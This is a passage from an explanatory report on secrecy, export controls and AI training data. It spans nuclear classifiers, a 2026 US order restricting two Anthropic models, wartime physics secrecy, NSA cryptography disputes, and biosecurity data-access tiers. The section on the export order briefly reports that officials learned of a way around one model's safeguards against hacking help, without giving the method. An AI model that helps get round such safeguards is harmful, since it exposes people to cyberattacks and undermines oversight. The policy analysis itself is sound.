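Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were therefore harmful, but harmful conversations are rare in real use. The lack of false alarms in the test is also limited evidence of accuracy. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of them. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system classified as harmless after reviewing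 several flagged conversations together.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the classifier "security theater", according to the institute. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, secrets can exist outside classified files, which weakens this objection. A model could produce Restricted Data by combining public facts correctly, as Morland did. Whether Claude can do this has to be tested, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the results of NNSA's year of testing. Khlaaf may be right about the secrets but wrong about the classifier's value, since it can also block explanations that are public but useful to a weapons program. That benefit is limited to closed models.

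### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict two finished AI models. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12 about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone.

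Fable 5 was built on Mythos 5 and had safeguards to keep users from reaching its hacking abilities. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around those safeguards. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company replied that the technique worked only in a narrow case, and that Anthropic could probably get similar help from other public models.

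The letter relied on two legal powers described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

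Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls two parts of this approach new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it. The firm found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

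Although much of the models' knowledge of hacking came from public sources, the exclusion for published information didn't protect Anthropic, because it had not published either model. If Anthropic had posted the weights online, it might have had a good argument that they were published and therefore outside the commercial rules. Export law can thus restrict a closed model with safeguards more easily than an open one without them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, later did about as well as Mythos 5 in British hacking tests.

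On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back.

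EFF argued that the order raised the same free-speech problem as the old controls on encryption software, and that it was especially suspect without clear and fair standards. The encryption cases support the first argument less well for a model than for source code, so the objection about standards is stronger. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

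A customer with employees in Canada also sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lifting the controls may make it harder to get a ruling, although the customer can point to Lutnick's threat to restore them.

A developer could remove a great deal of hacking data from training to avoid such an order and still receive one, because the letter set no level of ability below which a model would be exempt from controls. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical limits for everyone.

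### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on AI in October 2026, and the draft explicitly addresses technology that is already public. The draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

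| | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Anthropic, for two models | Exporters of the listed technologies |
| Foreigners' use through a website or programming interface | Required a license | Not covered |
| Technology already public | Generally outside the commercial export rules | Exempt if released as open source or described in papers |

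The Chinese exemption makes practical sense, because a license can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded. New open-source exports would still need a license, though through a simpler procedure. The American rules are more lenient and generally let a company publish unclassified software without asking first. Until China's final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). Chinese officials could use either licensing or registration to ask a developer to remove dangerous knowledge before it publishes a model's weights.

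## What secrecy in physics and cryptography achieved

Secrecy and export laws are based on the assumption that keeping information from people makes harm less likely. Physicists and cryptographers have tested that assumption several times since 1939, though never in controlled conditions. Some held back results that nobody else had, while others tried to contain facts already in libraries. The second case is closer to what an AI developer does when it omits public knowledge.

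### The physicists' silence

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more atoms, it starts a chain reaction, which could power a reactor or perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first and asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

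Szilard proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but delay printing and share manuscripts only among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. By spring 1939 most of the Americans and British he had approached were willing, and even Fermi agreed to hold back his group's papers. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would comply, feared losing credit and funding to anyone who didn't, and thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American news release had also led them to believe that the main finding was already public.

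On April 22, 1939, the Paris group, whose refusal alone had defeated the secrecy plan, published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

The Americans tried secrecy again in 1940. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their result showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to withhold it. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of.

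Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. But in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists who hadn't seen the connection published the first step of the same process. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, get journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The government took no part. In early 1941 the *Physical Review* received two letters announcing the discovery of plutonium, which it printed only after the war (APS News, 2024).

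The graphite measurement is the best evidence in this history that withholding a fact can matter, because German scientists made a specific mistake that the unpublished paper would have corrected. Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, which seems right, since Germany would still have had to build reactors and plants to extract the plutonium. The case is also weak evidence about withholding public knowledge, because the silence worked due to only a few people having the measurement and all of them agreeing to keep quiet.

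Withholding research can also reveal that there is a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts how he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Omitting papers from an AI model's training data leaves no gap in the journals, but a user who finds that a model can answer questions about all of virology except one technique might similarly infer that the technique was withheld on purpose.

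### A book about the bomb

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government published a book-length account of how it had made the atomic bomb. President Truman approved the release, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data (2017). The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, who wrote the account, argued in its preface that citizens can decide policy wisely only if they are informed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to show thousands of former employees exactly how much they were allowed to say. His foreword threatened severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more.

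Groves needed a rule for what to include in the Smyth Report. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains that he allowed the basic nuclear physics and cut nearly everything about the design of the bomb. He also wanted to cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because an average scientist would find that work extremely difficult without materials that were hard to get. In effect, Groves was estimating uplift, publishing what a competent outsider could soon work out and withholding what an outsider would struggle to reproduce. Smyth admitted he wasn't sure how to apply the rule. The finished report had two paragraphs on Hanford, the plutonium site that had used a fifth of the project's resources.

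Groves did reveal which methods of producing bomb material had worked, since he thought newspapers would make that obvious anyway. Critics objected at the time that the overall picture mattered most, because anyone who had it could work out the details. The Soviet Union quickly translated the report and tested a bomb in 1949. It also had spies inside the American project, so nobody can say how much the report contributed.

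Outsiders soon worked out some of what Groves had tried to keep secret. In the fall of 1945, nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, studied the Smyth Report and the prewar literature and wrote a book to show that secrecy was futile. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, reports that one chapter described implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, which the Smyth Report had left out. When an official accused them of having seen secret documents, their leader, William Stephens, replied that "implosion" was in Webster's dictionary.

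Two scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, advised the government to make no comment, because asking for specific cuts would show the authors which of their guesses were right. Groves insisted on removing the passage anyway, and the authors gave in. Their book appeared in late 1948, when it no longer seemed new. The government kept implosion secret until 1951, two years after the Soviet test.

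### Three physicists and a student

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory set out to learn whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb, began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the next year. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers but not classified material. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, they completed a plutonium implosion design after three person-years of work. A weapons designer told them afterwards that a bomb built from it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

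The result is strong evidence that secrecy no longer protected the basic design of a fission bomb. The physicists listed two advantages over the wartime scientists: they knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of literature on explosives and reactors. But the experiment's editor, James Frank, put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done it. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

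The design was the cheap part. By the experiment's own estimate, the reactor and processing plants for the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Over five years that comes to

60 + 5 × 10 = $110 million,

compared with three person-years of salary for the design. Physicists had foreseen this during the war. Szilard and James Franck argued that nobody could keep the ideas behind the bomb secret but that many nations could build one if they had the material, as the CERN Courier recounts. The slow spread of nuclear weapons therefore doesn't show that secrecy about their design worked, because controls on uranium and plutonium could account for it. Hazards that need no rare material, such as an attack on computers, lack this second barrier.

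In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wanted to make the same point about materials. He designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. He got an A, and the government classified the paper. Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon* reports that French and Pakistani callers asked for a copy after the press took up the story, and that he refused. People argued for months over whether the bomb would work. Since nobody built it, the episode is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment, where experts judged the design.

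Phillips's method is more informative than his result. His sources didn't give him the arrangement of explosives needed to set off the bomb. By his own account, reported in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, he got it by telephoning a division head at the chemical company DuPont and asking.

Officials had worried about this kind of help in the other cases too. At Livermore, the physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a member's raised eyebrow might reveal whether they were on the right track. In Pennsylvania, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb complained that the authors could test their guesses on former Los Alamos staff. Unlike a library, a model can answer follow-up questions, so people's success or failure with books is an imperfect guide to what they could do with a model.

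### Taking documents back

Governments have sometimes tried to withdraw information after releasing it. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The Princeton University Press edition, published a few weeks later, omitted the sentence, but the Russian translation included it word for word. According to the blog Restricted Data, the American physicist Arnold Kramish concluded in 1948 that a Soviet expert had compared the editions closely. A reader of the blog later found the sentence in the 1945 British edition, so the translators may have simply used that edition. Either way, the fact remained public, and the deletion made it more noticeable to anyone who compared the two American editions.

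The government had similar trouble in Pennsylvania. After the authors agreed to drop the section on implosion, officials wanted to collect every copy of the original manuscript, but there were 30 or 40, and the publisher had lost the list of who had them.

A much larger attempt became known in February 2006. Since 1999 the CIA, the Air Force and other agencies had been removing records from the open shelves of the US National Archives, some of which had been there for years. The historian Matthew Aid noticed because files he had already copied were missing. One was a 1950 CIA estimate that China probably would not enter the Korean War that year, which proved wrong within weeks. An official audit in April 2006 counted more than 25,000 withdrawn records, and more than a third of those sampled did not clearly qualify for secrecy. The withdrawals led more people to read some of the documents,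 because Aid and his colleagues posted some of their copies online.

Energy Department officials used to read the Atomic Energy Act as barring them from ever making declassified nuclear information secret again. Quist explains that regulations issued in 1998 let them classify newly produced information in a subject they had previously declassified, but only if that information has not spread widely.

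When an AI developer removes a subject from its next model, people still have the old model if it was open-weight. Anyone can then ask both versions the same questions and see where the answers differ, much as Kramish compared editions.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method, now called public-key cryptography, that lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. In 1977 three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical public-key system.

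That July an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineering society IEEE that its publications and conferences on cryptography might violate arms-export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. MIT paused mailing its RSA paper to people who had asked for it, then resumed. Hellman, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, presented his students' work himself at a conference that October. The warning delayed some copies of the paper but did not stop the research.

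Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, tried persuasion after two secrecy orders on private inventions caused protests. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The computer scientist George Davida, a member of the group who had received one of the secrecy orders, dissented. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse, and open research on cryptography kept growing.

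Software then made encryption harder to control. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for several years and dropped the case in 1996. The government relaxed its export rules in 2000, after Bernstein and others had challenged them in court. Strong encryption now protects ordinary web browsing and banking.

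The attempt to contain public cryptography did little to delay its spread, and it is not clear that success would have been desirable. Encryption has made it harder for police and spies to read messages, as Inman feared, but it also protects everyone from thieves. The officials who wanted to restrict it could describe the harm in detail, while the most valuable uses, such as online shopping, hardly existed yet. Developers deciding what to filter today can likewise describe the potential harms more easily than the future benefits.

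### Classify it or leave it alone

In January 1982 Inman told scientists to accept voluntary review in other fields too, or risk a public backlash and harsher laws. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the question. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union was acquiring much Western technology, but open university research accounted for very little of the resulting damage.

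The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the little that needed secrecy. For a narrow gray area in between, it accepted limited controls, such as keeping some foreign visitors out of a project, if the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or has both military and civilian uses and involves production techniques.
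- Sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Public knowledge fails the last condition because it is available from other sources, such as libraries. By the panel's reasoning, a government would have no case for restricting it, though that reasoning might not apply to a model's help in using it.

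President Reagan adopted the main idea in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It says that these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where national security requires control. It left restrictions in existing statutes, including export law, in place.

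The directive requires an agency to decide whether research is secret and to take responsibility for the decision. Officials can't quietly discourage publication of work they have chosen not to classify. The directive does not bind AI companies, and it was written with journals in mind, not training data. But a policy under which papers stay open to human readers while officials press companies to hide them from models would recreate the informal category between secret and open that the directive was meant to avoid.

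### The mystery of the seeds

Secrecy can also damage trust in work that is sound. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Those most widely used have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime number. To get b, the designers started from an arbitrary number called a seed and put it through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that b came from the seed. But the NSA had supplied the seeds with "no explanation or justification", as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) puts it.

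Skeptics worried that the NSA knew of a rare weakness and had tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. If one curve in 2<sup>k</sup> has the weakness, finding one takes about 2<sup>k</sup> attempts. The suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

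In October 2026, a team at Anthropic using its model Claude found that the elliptic curve seeds in FIPS 186-4 came from an ordinary random number generator somebody had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The accepted story had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made them from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, then forgot the wording. When a researcher filed a public-records request in 2019, NIST replied that it had no relevant documents, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

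Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and worked out how much room it leaves for cheating. Suppose the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. That gives

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2<sup>30</sup> choices.

The most worrying attack cryptographers had proposed needed 2<sup>70</sup>, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer in 2023, says years of speculation had harmed confidence in robust systems. Most researchers trusted the curves anyway, according to Anthropic, so the damage was mainly among people who couldn't judge the mathematics themselves.

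Nothing about the method seems to have been worth hiding. Poor record-keeping may explain the silence as well as any policy, and a few lines of documentation in 1997 would have prevented the controversy. An AI developer that filters its training data could avoid a similar dispute by recording how it chose what to remove.

In the 1970s the NSA influenced the design of DES, an IBM cipher that became the national standard, and many people suspected sabotage. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the designers had known since 1974 about a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept quiet because explaining the design would have revealed the attack.

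### How long secrets lasted

The time that people without access took to reach the same result is a rough measure of what secrecy achieved in several of these cases. British intelligence provides two more examples. Its mathematicians invented public-key cryptography before the Americans did and kept it secret until 1997.

| Secret | Insiders had it | Outsiders reached it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
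| Implosion | 1943 | About 1946 | 3 years |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| A system like RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | About 1990 | 16 years |
| Origin of the NIST seeds | 1997 | 2026 | 29 years |

The least useful secret had the longest gap, and few people had much reason to pursue it. For the others, the gap probably depended on how many capable people were working on the problem. AI may shorten such gaps, since a model helped find the seeds after people had spent years following a false story.

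The table understates how well secrecy works because it can include only secrets that somebody has since uncovered. The most successful ones are still unknown, even to historians. Officials can't be expected to name them, so their claims of success are hard to check. A short delay can also be very valuable, as with the graphite result, which had to be kept from Germany for only five years.

The gap is zero for a fact already in print, and none of these cases measured how long leaving such a fact out of a model would delay the people who rely on the model.

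## Dual-use biology, from publication review to data tiers

Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Governments classify some work on biological weapons, but universities and hospitals do much of the research on dangerous microbes and publish the results in ordinary journals. Scientists, editors and funders have had to decide case by case which experiments to allow and how much of the results to publish. Some biosecurity researchers now want governments to make similar decisions about AI training data.

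### Asilomar

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments, and to put off a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach.

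Those guidelines still apply, though in August 2026 NIH published a *Request for Comment* (2026) on a draft policy that would replace them and cover all biohazards. The current guidelines control how researchers handle organisms, not what they publish. The Asilomar organizers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so nobody there had to decide what to do when an experiment was safe but publishing its result would be dangerous.

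### Mousepox and the Fink report

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse plagues with a contraceptive virus reported that their modified mousepox virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, and even some vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and many readers worried that a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. The team had considered withholding the result but published it, partly because earlier papers already pointed in the same direction.

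Later that year, someone mailed anthrax spores to US journalists and senators. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink how to keep biological research from helping terrorists. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve review in advance. They are experiments that would:

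- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more harmful;
- make it spread more easily;
- let it infect new species;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

The Fink committee wanted university biosafety committees, which already reviewed recombinant DNA work, to check these experiments before they began. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. A group of journal editors had announced in 2003 that they would occasionally change or reject a paper if its dangers outweighed its benefits. On the committee's advice, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose recommendations were not binding.

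Advance review depends on someone foreseeing the danger. The mousepox team had set out to make mice infertile, so a reviewer might have found nothing in its proposal that was on the list.

### Two papers from 2005

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford submitted a mathematical model of a deliberate contamination of the US milk supply to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A senior health official asked the journal not to publish the paper, calling it "a road map for terrorists". The journal delayed it for about a month while its editors met with officials, then printed it. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, explained that a simple web search would turn up the critical information, and that the analysis showed the government and the dairy industry where they needed better protection.

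Alberts's first reason was that the facts Wein and Liu compiled were already public. This doesn't fully answer the official, because the two had also combined those facts to estimate how many people an attack would poison and which precautions would matter most. His second reason is stronger, since the people who could fix the weaknesses needed that estimate too.

In October 2005, *Nature* published the last part of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and *Science* published an account of the reconstructed virus. Both papers contained new information. Health officials asked the biosecurity board for a last-minute review, and the board unanimously supported publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the paper over the board's objection unless the government classified it. He was in effect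 applying the rule in NSDD-189 that officials should either classify research or leave it unrestricted.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, the biosecurity board asked journals to leave out scientific details for the first time. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin asked whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

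In December 2011 the board recommended that both journals print the general conclusions but omit the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the full papers. Alberts, who had since become editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend on whether the government produced a clear plan for giving them access.

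Supporters of omission argued that a pandemic could kill millions and that few people needed the details immediately. Opponents replied that health officials in countries with bird flu needed to know which changes in the virus to look for. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September, and reviewers had read the manuscripts, so the details were not entirely secret.

In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a small group in Geneva, mostly flu specialists and officials. They concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay was better than publishing partial ones, partly because nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the missing details. The people running it would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries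 and keep the details from spreading further. US officials had also found legal obstacles, including export law, which might have covered details shared only in private.

The board reconsidered in late March, after both teams had revised their papers. It voted to support full publication of both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, so it seemed less dangerous than early reports had suggested. The board also gave more weight to the findings' value for detecting dangerous strains. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his revised paper to *Science*, and he got one under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

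When the board reversed its position, it was judging revised papers, and the plan for sharing the withheld details had failed. It didn't conclude that omitting methods is always wrong, though the reversal is often taken as a defeat for censorship. Anyone who proposes to withhold biological information has to explain how legitimate users will still get it, which the board could not do in 2012.

### US policy in late 2026

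The US government issued a new policy on dual-use research on the day the board met in March 2012. Under the policy, agencies had to review research they funded if it involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins and could have any of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. The government gave universities a larger role in 2014 and created a special review for potential pandemic viruses in 2017. A 2024 policy combined these rules and covered many more agents. According to an NIH notice, its two categories were dual-use research of concern and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

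The 2024 policy barely took effect. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order pausing research that could make a natural pathogen or toxin more dangerous to Americans, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. Two days later, NIH withdrew its guidance on the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*. In June, NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others until a new policy was in place.

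The United States Government (2026) issued that policy on July 20. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. These are the same seven effects listed in the 2012 policy, and they include six of the Fink report's concerns and re-creating an extinct agent, as scientists did with the 1918 virus. But the new policy has no fixed list of agents, so researchers must judge the risk of any microbe or toxin they study.

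Research that might have such an effect can still get federal money if an independent review body recommends it and the researchers plan how to stay out of the prohibited category. Someone who gets a dangerous result by accident must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, which would suit a case like mousepox. An institution that commits a violation can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

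CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's complaint that the categories are so broad that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Officials deny this. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal preparedness office, the policy is not intended to prevent people from doing or publishing basic or applied research, and it doesn't prohibit developing vaccines and treatments. Who is right will depend partly on how reviewers interpret the policy's threshold for potentially dangerous work, a "non-trivial likelihood" of a harmful outcome.

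The policy requires relatively little of journals. It suggests that editors consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work, but it doesn't direct journals to omit methods. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. The government now intervenes mainly before an experiment, when there is no result to withhold.

The policy also does not restrict most AI work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if the research designs a new biological agent, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A plan to make the agent in a laboratory would fall under the policy. The White House will set up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. A university could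 therefore train a model on public virus data with federal money and publish the weights.

Much of the policy still depended on agencies in late 2026. They had until about November 17 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for that guidance, and research that NIH had paused had not resumed.

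The government is also tightening controls on materials. From July 2027, federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. This control is useful regardless of what a person has learned from a model.

### From papers to training data

The biosecurity board's members could read the H5N1 papers and imagine what a hostile biologist might do with them. Training data is harder to judge. A table of measurements for thousands of virus variants gives a reader no instructions, but a model trained on it may learn which changes matter and predict the properties of untested variants. Each laboratory's table might be harmless alone but contribute to a dangerous ability when a developer combines many of them.

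Most of the models concerned are specialized biology models rather than chatbots. Evo 2, for example, is a language model trained on DNA. It predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins and can propose new ones. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University explains that chatbots can teach biology to beginners, while specialized biology tools mainly let experts do things that were impossible before. Pannu expects the distinction to fade as AI agents learn to run the specialized tools.

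The developers of both models left some virus data out of the training sets, much as other companies filter weapons text out of language models' training data. Pannu told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous and have to guess. Others can also download the excluded data and train an open-weight model on it.

Pannu and her colleagues therefore want to control some data before it reaches the web. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The group published a related article in *Science* in February 2026. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls in general at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary.

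The proposal covers newly created data. Pannu thinks scrubbing existing data from the internet would be impossible and not worth the effort. Under the framework, governments would therefore keep some new information from becoming public. This is closer to the physicists' silence of 1940 than to leaving published papers out of a model's training data, although qualified scientists would still have access.

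### The five levels

Bloomfield and colleagues assign data to a level according to what an AI model could learn from it. They distinguish a virus's genetic sequence from functional data, which links features of the virus to properties such as how easily it spreads.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None, apart from optional monitoring |
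| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Registered users, access logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals survive, change hosts or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, work in a secure environment |
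| BDL-4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Advance screening, work in a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

The BDL names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. An experiment in a high-security laboratory can produce BDL-0 data.

Pannu thinks about 99% of biological data would stay fully open, but calls this a guess because nobody keeps a complete count. She expects the two highest levels to affect a few dozen laboratories at most. The percentage is a poor measure of what science would lose, because small datasets can be very valuable. Pannu says the protein structures used to train AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, would fit on a thumb drive. The restricted 1% might also include most of the data in a virologist's own field.

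Some of the proposed controls don't work well yet. Hidden marks are hard to preserve when people edit data or use it in a laboratory, and concealing data from researchers while they analyze it may be impossible. At the higher levels, the database would also contain decoys, false records that alert its managers when somebody opens them. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that decoys need careful design so that honest researchers don't use them by accident.

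### Bringing the code to the data

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. This is a secure computer system that lets them analyze data without taking a copy away. The process has several steps:

1. A researcher applies with a stated purpose and signs an agreement on how to use the data.
2. The researcher sends a program to the environment, which runs it on isolated machines.
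3. Reviewers check the results for dangerous sequences or instructions.
4. Only results that pass the check leave the environment.

Health researchers already work this way through OpenSAFELY, which lets them study patient records in England by submitting code, without seeing the records. It is a good precedent for protecting sensitive data, but existing environments of this kind haven't been used to train large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues say such training may need special computing clusters or partnerships with big cloud companies, and they want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to take part.

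In 2012, the H5N1 board had no way to let qualified people use information that the public couldn't see. A trusted research environment would provide one, but it can't fully replace publication. Under the proposal, nobody could export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, so other scientists would have to enter the environment to test it.

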